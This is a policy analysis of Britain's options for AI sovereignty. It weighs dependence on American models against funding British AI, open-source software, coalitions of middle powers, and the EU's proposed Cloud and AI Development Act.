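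The reorganisation may matter more for how well the government can carry out the policy. TBI advises governments to coordinate from the centre and combine their demand, so that suppliers face one large customer. Narayan's seat in cabinet should help, especially as the Institute for Government says the old department struggled at first to influence the rest of Whitehall. But Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* reported that three departments now share responsibility for AI. Two weeks after the announcement, MPs were still asking the government to clarify ministers' responsibilities, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

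### What delay or a weaker model would cost

The economic argument for using foreign AI is that Britain would lose output if it waited for a home-grown substitute or settled for a worse one. Song and colleagues say that for many countries widespread use of AI will bring "far greater returns" than the race to train the most advanced systems, but they don't quantify those returns in their executive summary.

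The size of the loss depends almost entirely on how much AI will raise output. Britain produces roughly £3tn a year, so if the best AI eventually raised output by 1 per cent, the gain would be about £30bn a year. If the country reached each stage of that improvement a year late, it would lose about £30bn in total. If it was on time but used a model that gave only nine tenths of the benefit, it would eventually lose about £3bn every year.

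| Eventual gain from the best AI | Total cost of a one-year delay | Yearly cost of a model with nine tenths of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of output | £3bn | £0.3bn |
| 1% of output | £30bn | £3bn |
| 3% of output | £90bn | £9bn |

A ban on foreign models would be a very expensive precaution if the gain were 3 per cent. If it were only 0.1 per cent, using the weaker model would cost less each year than many government programmes, and that might be worth paying to avoid the risk of a cut-off.

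The evidence for choosing between these rows is weak. A trial can show that someone finishes a task sooner with AI, but the economy gains only if the employer puts the saved time to use. Good evidence on the benefits of AI wouldn't settle the matter either, because trials that compare workers with and without AI don't measure how much better the best model is than the next best. The difference is probably close to zero for a chatbot about garden waste, but it could be large for finding flaws in software, because an attacker might have the better model. Kendall said that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had verified Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model could find new vulnerabilities.

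Supporters of British technology promise growth too. In a report for the telecoms company BT, quoted by the House of Lords Library, the consultancy Assembly estimated that wider use of sovereign digital services could bring "significant economic benefits". It expected more investment in local data centres and smaller losses of data and intellectual property. BT might hope to sell some of those services, so this estimate deserves at least as much caution as TBI's.

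The calculation also assumes that Britain must choose a single model. Britain could instead use the best foreign model every day and keep a weaker one ready for emergencies. It would pay for the reserve but lose no output in normal years. TBI's own advice to keep some computing capacity at home follows the same reasoning. The economic argument is therefore strong against replacing good foreign AI with something worse, but it doesn't apply to keeping a backup.

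### Which dependencies are unacceptable

A policy of accepting some dependence needs a way to decide how much is too much. In November 2025, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee called for a "more structured" approach to identifying where Britain needs its own capability. The government replied in February that it recognised the risk of depending too much on foreign suppliers and wanted to protect high-growth sectors and increase Britain's leverage. According to the House of Lords Library, the committee said the reply did not identify "which dependencies are unacceptable and must be reduced", and that the European Union, Japan and the United States were developing clearer models.

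The government has set some priorities. Its industrial strategy names six technologies in which it wants sovereign capability, including AI and semiconductors. In the March debate Narayan listed four areas for the government's Sovereign AI Unit: new kinds of chip, new model designs, AI for science, and AI for robots and vehicles. Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2026) shows that when an MP asked later that month which minimum capabilities Britain needed to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, Narayan again referred to the existing strategies.

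These are lists of things Britain would like to be good at, but the committee had asked which dependencies Britain could not tolerate. A country might build an excellent drug-discovery industry while its hospitals relied on one foreign model for triage. There are better reasons for the government's reluctance, since a published list would show suppliers and hostile states where Britain is weakest, and Sim and colleagues warn that any fixed list of strategic technologies soon goes out of date. But ministers could keep the list secret and publish the criteria behind it, and the committee's criticism stands until they do something like this.

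The think tank Re:State has suggested a system's sensitivity as one possible criterion. In *Sovereignty by design*, Feeney (2026) proposes basing security and privacy requirements on how sensitive a system is, and rejects both complete sovereignty and complete reliance on foreign technology. A system that handled intelligence reports, for example, might have to run on British premises with staff the government had vetted. Feeney also wants planning reform so that private companies can build data centres more easily.

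This would stop the government from spending heavily to protect systems that hardly need it. It would work less well if officials judged sensitivity mainly by how secret the data is. An ambulance service's software for predicting demand may contain few secrets, but people could die if it stopped. The rules would need to cover how long a service could manage without its supplier as well as who could see its data. Officials would also have to consider the combined effect of failures, since a hundred councils could each lose a minor chatbot without much harm, but losing all their AI tools on the same day would be a serious problem.

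### What Britain has to bargain with

The AI Security Institute is probably Britain's most distinctive asset. It has more than a hundred technical experts, and Narayan told the human rights committee that its access to models before release was "unparalleled globally". AI companies get a respected outside test of their systems, and Britain gets early warning about new models. But threatening to withdraw this testing would give Britain little leverage, because the institute has no statutory power to demand access. If the relationship broke down, Britain would lose its early access, while the companies could look for testers elsewhere.

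Britain's strength in chip design looks more like ASML's position. Arm, based in Cambridge, designs the processor architecture used in almost every smartphone and in a growing number of AI servers. But the limits Sim and colleagues found in the Dutch case apply to Arm too. It is a private company that makes its money by licensing its designs around the world, and a government that restricted those licences would damage Arm and encourage its customers to switch to other designs.

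Talent attracts companies to Britain. Many of the people who develop Google's Gemini models work at its subsidiary DeepMind in London, and Google would not want to lose them. That gives Google a reason to stay on good terms with the government. But ministers cannot order researchers to stop work, and they could move abroad.

The British market is useful but small, with about 3 per cent of world demand for cloud services, according to Sim and colleagues. Combining public-sector contracts, or pooling demand with allies, would strengthen Britain's bargaining position. American companies have also promised large investments, including $30bn from Microsoft, and a finished data centre is hard to move. The National Health Service has unusually complete patient records, which AI developers would like to use. But Onwurah told MPs that nearly half of adults say they would opt out of sharing their data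 if a private foreign company ran the platform.

Britain's intelligence ties with the United States give Washington a reason to treat Britain better than most countries. But Britain would struggle to use those ties as a threat, because weakening them would also hurt Britain. In June, they were not enough to win Britain the exemption it requested from the US order. The British government's existing partnership with Anthropic did not prevent the order either.

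These assets are more useful in bargaining with companies than with the US government. They can help Britain get early access, better prices, local investment and perhaps the audit rights that TBI recommends, but companies cannot promise that the US government will not interfere with the service. Audit rights matter because, as the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge argues, a government with access to advanced technology may still be vulnerable if it cannot inspect the algorithms that manage its energy grids or contest the terms for its health data.

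The US government mostly wants Britain to change its laws. According to the House of Lords Library, it has reportedly sought changes to the Online Safety Act, which regulates harmful content, and to the digital services tax, which raised £808m in 2024–25, much of it from American companies. In December 2025 the US suspended a technology agreement with Britain, and in April President Trump reportedly threatened a "big tariff" if the tax stayed. Britain could offer concessions on either law in return for a promise of access to AI. It would then give up some control over its taxes or online safety, and a later president might not keep the promise.

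## The view that Britain should build and own more of its AI

A country with good AI of its own would depend less on promises from Washington. Between July and October 2026, the government's science advisers, a group of technology executives, the head of the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body UKAI pressed ministers to build more British AI. They asked for anything from a £20bn construction programme to a few small models, and most expected Britain to keep using foreign AI as well.

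### The letter asking for £20 billion

In late September Cosine, a British AI company, coordinated an open letter to Andy Burnham and Kanishka Narayan. Koopman (2026) reports in *'Resilience or reliance'* that senior figures from BT, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, HPE, Kainos and Sopra Steria signed it. The signatories warned that countries without reliable compute and models of their own would come to depend on others' decisions.

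The signatories asked for at least £20bn over five years. Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, adds PA Consulting to the list and says the sum includes co-investment with private companies and procurement guarantees (promises to buy). The Treasury would therefore not have to provide all of it. The money would pay for compute, electricity supply, data centres and networks for government, defence, universities and strategic industries. The signatories also asked for easier planning rules, a fast purchasing route for urgent national needs, and support for British models in fields such as cyber security and science.

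The signatories gave the government 90 days to publish a "Sovereign AI Capability Plan". The deadline is 27 December if counted from the day City AM reported the letter. They also want a ten-year strategy with cross-party support, so that companies can invest with more certainty.

Many of the signatories sell what they want the government to buy. BT runs networks, Kainos and Sopra Steria build computer systems for public bodies, and HPE builds supercomputers. Quantum Zeitgeist's *UK Launches £500M AI Fund, Backs First 7 Startups* lists Cosine among the first companies to receive free compute from the government's Sovereign AI Fund.

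At least four of the eight organisations named in the press belong to foreign groups. Telefónica is Spanish, Leonardo Italian, HPE American and Sopra Steria French. They could all benefit from a programme that put infrastructure in Britain, but one that reserved the work for British-owned firms might exclude them. "Sovereign" in this letter probably refers more to location and control than to shareholders' nationality.

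### Williamson and the science advisers

George Williamson asked for much less. In the *Guardian* interview that Stan summarises, he said Britain "shouldn't depend solely on systems we can't inspect or control". He wanted the country to have some AI it could use without anyone's permission, and mentioned defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare as areas that already rely on the technology. He accepted that the Turing Institute could not match the budgets of the big AI companies, but suggested that it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups to use.

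Williamson previously ran the government unit that makes gadgets for Britain's spy agencies, so he has experience with equipment that has to work without a foreign supplier's consent. He also has an interest in a national model, because it would give his institute a clear role. The government, which is its main funder, had demanded a change of direction before he took over this year, and he has made national resilience the institute's main focus.

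The warning that Britain risks becoming a "high-value AI customer" came from the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet. It wrote to Narayan in July, and the letter became news on 19 October. Koopman (2026) reports in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* that the council fears that without urgent action Britain will buy a lot of AI but have little say over how it develops. The council wants the government to map the country's AI infrastructure, put one official in charge of coordinating investment, and strengthen skills, research and access to data. It also suggests testing British models in public services, using time on national supercomputers, and considering an open-source model that the Turing Institute has proposed.

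The council has nothing to sell, though its members' universities and companies could benefit from more research money. Its letter is also the most careful of these appeals. The council asks ministers to decide where Britain needs its own capability and where "dependence is acceptable", and it wants Britain to keep access to the best international systems. The Business and Trade Committee had already made a similar request without success.

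### UKAI's campaign for a single plan

Two days before the Budget, Koopman reported that UKAI, which represents more than 270 AI businesses, had asked the chancellor, John Healey, for a national sovereign AI strategy with substantial funding. UKAI's chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the government's existing programmes but complained that "nothing joins them together". He warned that Britain could become a "vassal state" of the countries that control its AI infrastructure. UKAI's members would expect to receive much of any new money, and they would also learn from a strategy which products the state was likely to buy.

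Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, quoted by Woollacott, called piecemeal funding "tactical at best" and wanted sovereign AI in the defence budget. That would make AI projects compete with ships and ammunition for money, but it might protect them when civilian departments had to make cuts.

UKAI also pointed to a recent Google Cloud failure that disrupted banks, businesses and courts. The failure is a good reason to have a second supplier but a weak reason to prefer a British one, because a bank that moved everything to a single British provider would be just as exposed to the next fault.

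### Who gains when Britain owns the company

The economic case for ownership is that profits, skills and tax receipts go mainly to the country where a company has its owners and staff. To consider owners and staff separately, suppose a group of hospitals pays £10m a year for AI software. The supplier spends £6m on staff and £2m on compute, leaving £2m of profit.

If the staff work in Britain, £6m of wages stays here whether the owners are British or American. If the supplier also declares its profit here, the Treasury collects £0.5m of corporation tax at 25 per cent. British ownership then keeps the remaining £1.5m of profit here, a quarter as much as employing the staff here does. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, for example, and its researchers still work in London while the profits belong to Google's shareholders.

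Ownership matters more over time, because the owner decides where to put the next laboratory and a successful software company's profits can grow much faster than its wage bill. But a foreign buyer has to pay for those future profits. If the price is fair, British founders and investors get the value early and can put it into new companies. The country still loses the managers who learn to run a large firm, the suppliers who grow with it, and some influence over what it does in a crisis, all of which are harder to price.

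### Why British firms leave before they grow large

In November 2025 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee said this loss had reached a "crisis point" and that the economy was starting to "bleed out". Its report describes one promising company after another moving abroad to grow. Britain has four of the world's top ten universities, but only three of the hundred companies that spend most on industrial research, and none of the ten biggest spenders. The committee feared that Britain was becoming an "incubator economy" that raises young companies for other countries.

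The committee asked for clearer leadership, more investment from institutions such as pension funds, and a binding target for how much departments spend with innovative small British firms. The government replied that Britain has the world's third-largest venture capital market, with over £17bn invested in the previous year, though it admitted that scaling up had been a problem for decades. The positions are compatible, because the committee also praised Britain's start-ups and its complaint was about what happens to them later.

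The figures on research spending are weaker evidence than they look, because they show that Britain has few giant research companies but not that it has lost any. A country that specialises in finance and other services would score badly even if no technology firm had ever left. A *Forbes* list of the 50 most promising private AI companies, cited by the House of Lords Library, is more relevant. It includes 44 American companies and one British company, the video-maker Synthesia. But Germany, France and Canada also have one each, and Sweden has two, so only America's position is exceptional. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised about 80 per cent of the 50 companies' total funding.

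### What the Sovereign AI Fund offers

The government's main answer to this problem is a £500m venture fund that began investing in April 2026. It usually buys stakes worth £1m to £10m, according to the UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups*. The companies it backs also receive help with procurement, data and regulation, and money for up to ten fast-tracked visas, as Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) explains.

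The free compute may be worth more to some founders than the cash. Each company can have up to a million hours of processor time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer described in the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That equals about 114 AI chips running nonstop for a year, which is plenty for developing a specialised model but far too little for a frontier model.

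The fund started with seven companies. Only Callosum, whose software divides AI work among different kinds of chip, received an equity investment at first. Five others, including Cosine, signed agreements that let the fund invest first when they next raise money. These agreements give the state an option on the companies' growth at little cost, but as a result, early counts of "backed" companies included several in which the state owned nothing.

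The pace increased after the summer. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) announced one deal in August, and three more followed in November:

- Potential Sciences, which is developing AI for designing medicines, received cash and compute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).
- Fractile, a chip designer with offices in Bristol and London, received money from both the fund and the state-owned British Business Bank, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).
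- Agon, a defence company, raised $70m from a group of investors that included the fund and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. Wraight (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*, reports that the state did not disclose its share.

The size of the Fractile investment is uncertain. *The Telegraph* reported that the fund was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds", according to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*. Even £200m would be 40 per cent of the original fund and twenty times its usual maximum investment. The newspaper may have included the British Business Bank's money or confused the state's share with the whole round, which was about $700m.

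### What the AI hardware plan buys

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the hardware plan on 8 June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The House of Lords Library lists the plan's contents, and the largest items add up to the £1.1bn in the article's headline.

| Part of the plan | Amount | What the money is for |
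|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | £750m | A national research machine that combines several kinds of chip, including £400m for specialised chips |
| Venture fund | Up to £150m | A British Business Bank investment in a new hardware fund led by Playground Global |
| Innovation | £120m | Development programmes, including at least £20m more for a laboratory that tests new AI hardware |
| Skills | £80m | £48m for semiconductor skills, £12m for doctoral training in chip design and £20m to support 500 more PhD students |

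The Library describes the £1.1bn as public and private investment, but Narayan told Parliament "we are investing £1.6bn", adding the whole £1.1bn to the fund's £500m. The four items in the table all look like public commitments, so it is unclear which part of the £1.1bn is private. The plan also includes an £18m programme for hardware security, which may be part of the innovation budget.

More than two thirds of the money is for one computer. That could still help British chip companies, because a young chip designer needs a first large customer more than another grant. If the government buys £400m of specialised chips and some of them are British, other customers can see the British chips doing real work. But the £400m is a "procurement opportunity", and foreign companies may win it. In June the government had not yet bought the machine, and the doctoral students will take years to train,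 so the plan will produce results more slowly than the fund. The hardware venture fund also shows how hard it is to keep such a programme British, since Playground Global is a Californian firm.

### Picking winners

Governments have a poor reputation for choosing which companies to support, because officials risk other people's money and find it hard to abandon a failing project. The Sovereign AI Fund responds, in EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*, that professional investors make its decisions. Its chair, James Wise, is a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton Capital. According to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed "Craig David would blush at"* (2026), Wise requires every company to have "the potential to be a huge commercial success". Some venture capitalists had predicted that the fund would be slow and bureaucratic, but it backed seven companies on its first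 day and made three deals in one month, which suggests they were wrong.

This reply addresses incompetence better than waste. If a company is likely to be a huge commercial success, private investors may fund it anyway, in which case state money makes little difference. The case for the fund is stronger when it provides things that only a government can supply, such as visas, supercomputer time and public contracts.

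Commercial success is also a different aim from sovereignty. A founder who sells to an American company for £1bn has succeeded commercially, and the taxpayer would share in the profit, but the models and staff might then belong to the kind of company Britain wanted to rely on less.

### British firms with foreign owners

The fund does not require its companies to stay in Britain. Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* says this is probably right, because compulsion rarely produces the best companies. A founder with several offers would refuse money that came with a ban on moving, and the fund would be left with founders who had no other offer. But the law firm also says the incentives then have to be good enough to compete with those abroad.

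State support is strongest when a company is small. The Lords committee found that British start-ups do well early and leave when they need large sums, but the British fund's £10m is an early-stage investment. The European Union's planned Scaleup Europe Fund has €5bn and will invest €100m or more at a time, according to Travers Smith. Tech.eu reports that for later rounds the British fund promises introductions to the world's best investors and a "hotline" to the British Business Bank. Many of those investors are American, so the introductions could move ownership abroad. Fractile's funding round may be a sign that the state is now willing to take part in larger rounds.

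In *Who owns the future?*, Darling (2026) used freedom of information requests to show that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed by July had American owners from the start. The total was small, and three of the original seven would have been enough to exceed a third. A start-up may also set up an American parent company to attract American investors while its staff remain in London. Britain then keeps the wages and skills but has less control, since the parent company must obey American law.

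Ministers have one stronger tool in the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets them block a takeover that threatens national security and requires buyers of many AI companies to notify the government first. They cannot use it just to keep profits or jobs in Britain, and it does not stop a company from opening its next office in San Francisco.

### British products that run on foreign technology

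A British company can also depend on foreign suppliers as much as its customers do. HPE built Isambard-AI, the machine that provides the fund's free compute, with Nvidia chips. Fractile designs its chips in Britain, but the most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan.

Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, who signed the £20bn letter, says in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* that a business can achieve "operational sovereignty" with secure local hosting, open-weight models and systems that can switch between suppliers. He says it still lacks "strategic sovereignty" if foreign companies control the most capable models. By that standard, neither the fund, the hardware plan nor Williamson's smaller models would make Britain sovereign. Tristan Shortland of the technology company Infinity Group adds in the same article that sovereignty "doesn't automatically create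 capability".

Supporters can answer that Britain does not need to own every layer to be better off. Callosum's software could make it easier to replace Nvidia's chips with another company's, and a good British chip would give Nvidia's customers an alternative even if it were made in a Taiwanese factory. This is a sound argument for investments that make a foreign supplier easier to replace. It does not justify investing in a British chatbot company that resells an American model, although the label "sovereign" is applied to that too.

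### How the Budget answered

Healey presented his first Budget on 28 October and told MPs that AI was the clearest case for an active state. The AI measures came to more than £700m, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). About two thirds of that was for security, including £165m for defence against biological threats, £120m for the AI Security Institute and £70m for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Sovereign AI Fund got another £60m, which makes it 12 per cent larger.

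The £20bn letter asked for an average of £4bn a year. In HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government expects to meet its fiscal rule on investment with £24bn to spare in 2029–30, so £4bn of public investment that year would use about a sixth of the margin. The government could perhaps afford that, but it would have to put AI ahead of other uses of the money, and rising debt interest had already reduced its room for manoeuvre.

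Ministers adopted some of the campaigners' language. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan said in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which also promised new chip-design capability in Edinburgh. The announcement also welcomed up to £200m in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which a new biosecurity laboratory can spend on their models. That is more than three times the increase in the Sovereign AI Fund. The credits give a laboratory meant to protect national security a strong reason to build its work around American AI.

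The Budget did not give UKAI the single plan it wanted. It added more programmes to those that Flagg had called unconnected, although a strategy could still appear in the 10 Year Plan or the next spending review, both of which the Treasury has promised. The science advisers had already got part of what they wanted in August, when HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) opened a route for start-ups into public services.

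The government came closest to the letter in its policy on data centres. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published on Budget day, estimated that Britain will need 6 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by 2030 to protect its national interest. Developers who want special help from the government must meet tests that include prioritising British suppliers and contributing to the use of British AI hardware. Healey also promised faster electricity connections, but *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reported the next day that projects were stuck in the planning system.

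## The view that open software and allies are the way out

The campaigners for British AI mostly assume that a country becomes less dependent by owning more. Nesta, a British innovation charity, complains that digital sovereignty has turned into "a race to own things". Two other proposals put less weight on ownership. One is to use open software, which anyone may inspect, change and move, so that it matters less who wrote it. The other is to pool technology, money or buying power with friendly countries, so that no member has to deal with Washington or a large supplier alone. Many people support both, but neither requires the other. A British council could adopt open software without asking any other country, and allies could pool entirely closed technology.

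### The case for openness

The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free speech online, argued for a "digital commons" of open technologies in its April 2026 report, *Tech Giants and Giant Slayers*. Killock (2026) treats this as a separate approach from buying closed British software. The report's slogan is "Public Code for Public Money". Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat technology spokesman in the Lords, says in a foreword that Britain cannot be entirely self-sufficient and should rely on open source and open standards.

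He gives the example of the Scottish police, who discovered that their data passed through Microsoft servers in more than a hundred countries. Microsoft reportedly answered that "no one else had asked" when asked why it would not guarantee data sovereignty. The police could have decided where their data went if they had been able to run the software on their own machines, though an open licence alone would not have solved the problem.

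Amanda Brock of OpenUK recommends much the same remedy as the Open Rights Group, but for different reasons. The group fears that an American president could paralyse the British government by closing down US-owned systems. Brock thinks that much of the hostility to American technology is a reaction to its success, and says that attacks made in the name of sovereignty have contributed to US tariffs. According to the House of Lords Library, she wants technology to be "open and visible" and says that 96 per cent of commercial software already depends to some degree on open-source code. That figure shows how much British companies gain from a worldwide pool of code, but they also depend heavily on American suppliers, so using open code does not rule out such dependence.

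### What an open licence gives and what it leaves out

An open-source licence lets anyone use a program, study its source code, change it and pass on copies. If a council uses such a program to manage housing-benefit claims and the supplier doubles its price, the council can hire another company to run the same program with the same data formats. The handover would still cost money, but much less than replacing the program. A foreign government's order also could not delete the copy that the council already has.

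The council would still need someone to maintain the program. Programs need constant security fixes, and the people who write those fixes may be volunteers or employees of a foreign company. If they stop, the licence still gives the council the right to fix the code, which Public Digital calls agency, but the council may not have anyone who can do it, which Public Digital calls capacity.

An open program may still run on Amazon's servers and Nvidia's chips. Killock's report discusses RISC-V, an open standard that lets anyone design a compatible processor without paying for a licence. A company that uses it still needs a factory to make the chip. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, counts eight layers on which a country's control over AI depends, including data, computing capacity, energy and education. An open licence mainly affects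 the layer of software and models.

Openness helps users less with AI models than with ordinary programs. The parameters of an open-weight model are billions of numbers, which nobody can read as a programmer reads source code. Developers often keep the training data secret, so a user can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it or check everything that went into it. Some also attach conditions that a true open-source licence would not allow.

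Clement-Jones says that open source generates £4 for every £1 invested. This is a weak guide to what the Treasury would get back, because anyone in the world can use open code and much of the benefit of British spending could go abroad. Britain benefits from other countries' spending in the same way. The better argument is that open source lets a public body choose who maintains its software, which has some value even if the software is no cheaper.

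### Joining other middle powers

Openness gives customers more choice but gives Britain little influence over the companies that train frontier models. IPPR, which is more concerned with that influence, says Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint on its own, even with ambitious reform, and that the best route is to work with other middle powers that bring "substantive pooled capability". Together they could become indispensable. IPPR expects Britain to keep using American frontier models but wants the United States to need something in return, partly because Washington has already restricted access to advanced AI.

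The foreign-affairs think tank Chatham House places this idea among several others. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches:

- **Specialise** in one part of the AI supply chain, as the Netherlands does with chip-making machines.
- **Align** with the United States or China, as the United Arab Emirates did when it accepted American conditions in return for compute.
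- **Share** sovereignty with other countries to gain influence.
- **Hedge** by using AI from several countries, so that trouble with one does less damage.

IPPR's proposal combines specialising with sharing, because each member has to bring something the others lack. The British government already tries to specialise, and it mostly aligns with the United States. Aligning can make sharing harder, because the stronger partner may ask for limits on work with others, as the United States did in the Emirates. Hedging is difficult for frontier models because few countries make them, although open-weight models make it easier.

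Chatham House also argues that not even the United States or China can be fully self-sufficient in AI, because the supply chains are too interconnected. The case for a coalition depends on this, because if the United States could make everything itself, its allies would have nothing to bargain with.

### What the members would pool

Countries gain much more from pooling money to train a model than from pooling it to build a reserve of computing capacity. Suppose five countries each have £400m to spend on protection against losing American AI. If they train a model together, they can spend £2bn on it and each can have a complete copy. If they build a shared reserve of computing capacity, they get £2bn worth of machines, but an American order like the one in June would affect all five at once. Each would then need its share immediately and would get about £400m worth, roughly what it could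 have built alone.

A shared reserve therefore protects well against a fire or a power failure in one country, but not against the danger that worries IPPR. Pooling works better for things the members can pay for once and copy, such as models, software and safety tests. Even so, £2bn is probably less than half the cost of the chips for xAI's Colossus 2 supercomputer, so five countries on this budget could not expect to match the leading American models.

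Countries can also pool their purchases, which gives a supplier more to lose by treating one of them badly. They can pool chokepoints too. The Dutch machines are already close to irreplaceable, so British chip designs would add little to the technical threat. But Washington would find it harder to punish several countries than to punish the Netherlands alone.

The Bennett School of Public Policy wants Britain to lead a coalition of middle powers that develops common AI standards, so that systems from different countries can work together. Such standards would make it easier to switch suppliers, but Britain would still need another supplier to switch to.

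### Why a member might leave

The United States could split such a coalition by restricting a new model and privately offering one member an exemption. That country would have to choose between securing access for its own hospitals and companies and protecting its partners' bargaining position. Britain might be the first to accept, since it asked for an exemption from the June order and its intelligence ties make it a natural candidate for one.

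A member would have more reason to stay if leaving meant losing something it used every day, such as updates to a joint model or cheaper contracts. It might also doubt that the American offer would last, since a later president could withdraw it. Binding law helps too, as in the EU, whose members accept common rules and a common court. A looser group that included Britain, Canada and Japan would have to rely on its members' interests and on their memory of who had let them down.

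Openness and pooling can conflict. If the members released their joint model under an open licence, a country that left could keep using it and download each new version without paying. If they kept it closed, members would have a reason to stay, but outsiders could not inspect or improve it. They could perhaps publish the model and reserve computing time and technical support for members.

### France's sovereign cloud

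France's attempt to build a national cloud service is a warning for both proposals. In 2012 the French state put €75m into each of two competing companies, Cloudwatt (led by Orange and Thales) and Numergy (led by SFR and Bull). Neither attracted enough customers. Orange bought out its partners in Cloudwatt in 2015 and closed the service in early 2020, while SFR absorbed Numergy.

Bracken pointed to political ignorance and a shortage of money, but France also split its funds between two rival companies instead of pooling them. It did not require public bodies to buy from either company, so it funded both without guaranteeing them any customers.

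Cloudwatt was built on OpenStack, an open-source system for running data centres. Customers could inspect much of the code and in principle move to another company that used OpenStack. This openness did not make up for Cloudwatt's having a narrower range of services than Amazon. Orange and Thales have since joined ventures that sell Microsoft's and Google's cloud technology under French control. Clement-Jones writes that France "has secured genuine control over government systems", but these ventures suggest that it controls who operates some of them, while the software remains American.

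### How the European Union would grade its suppliers

The European Union is now trying to create the demand that France left out. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, presented a package on technological sovereignty. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* notes that the package was not a reaction to the June suspension, which came nine days later. The most important part for public buyers is the Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). It says that three non-European companies control over 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, and that European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

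The Act would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) and the legal analysis in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) give the main conditions:

| Level | Who can qualify | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provider with a company and normally its servers in the EU, whoever owns it | The provider assesses itself |
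| 2 | A foreign-owned provider too, if it can prevent its owner or a foreign government from reading customers' data or disrupting the service | An independent auditor, every year |
| 3 | A provider under EU control, or under the control of an approved "associated" country, with staff who are EU citizens | An independent auditor, every year |
| 4 | A provider under EU control, with no exception for associated countries, that also has effective control over all its software | An independent auditor, every year |

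Each member state would have to review its public services, identify those that help preserve public order and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. It would have to consider how sensitive the data is, what would happen if a foreign state obtained it unlawfully, and what would happen if the service stopped. Ambulance software that holds little sensitive data could therefore still need a high level. A body using an unsuitable service would have up to 12 months to switch. All other public bodies would need at least level 1. Buyers could make an exception if no adequate service existed, no suitable supplier came forward or the cost was disproportionate.

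This is a fairly direct answer to British MPs' question to their government about which dependencies are unacceptable, but it may be hard to apply at level 2. The House of Lords Library cites a June 2025 hearing at which a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He said he could not. An honest auditor might refuse level 2 to a company that gave the same answer, unless the customer held the encryption keys or the company had found another way to prevent itself from accessing the data.

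The levels cover software but not hardware, so a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia chips. Public bodies buying innovative AI systems would have to give credit for a bidder's contribution to European technology, but this credit must not be decisive.

The Act would also let public bodies lend each other spare data-centre capacity for no more than it costs them. The Commission could buy cloud services and AI systems for several countries at once, as a wholesaler if necessary. The Act would encourage public bodies to use open-source components and would create a free catalogue of software they have published for reuse.

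### Where the Act stands

The Act was still a proposal on 18 November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service last updated *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments both have to agree to it. A week before that update, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament wanted the law to increase Europe's control over essential technologies and help its industry compete.

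Even if the Act were agreed quickly, it would not change much before the end of the decade. It would apply a year after coming into force, and member states would have that same year to finish their first reviews. If it came into force in mid-2027, public bodies might not have to leave unsuitable services until mid-2029.

American companies and European campaigners object to the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act for opposite reasons. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, gives the view of a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, expects the law to preserve the status quo. They calculate that about 70 per cent of public-sector activity would stay at level 1, outside the detailed risk review,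 and they think level 2 leaves room for "sovereign" services that involve the large American providers. They want public bodies to choose open source first and to use several suppliers by default.

Both objections may be partly right. The rules could be costly for a small American provider and shut it out, while Microsoft and Amazon could afford to set up whatever European companies and controls were required. The law would then reduce competition without reducing dependence much.

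### What it could mean for Britain

Britain is outside the EU, so a British cloud company would count as foreign. To sell even a level 1 service, it would need a company in the EU and normally servers there. It could try for level 2 in the same way as an American firm. It could reach level 3 only if the Commission approved Britain as an associated country, and it could not reach level 4 as long as its owners were British.

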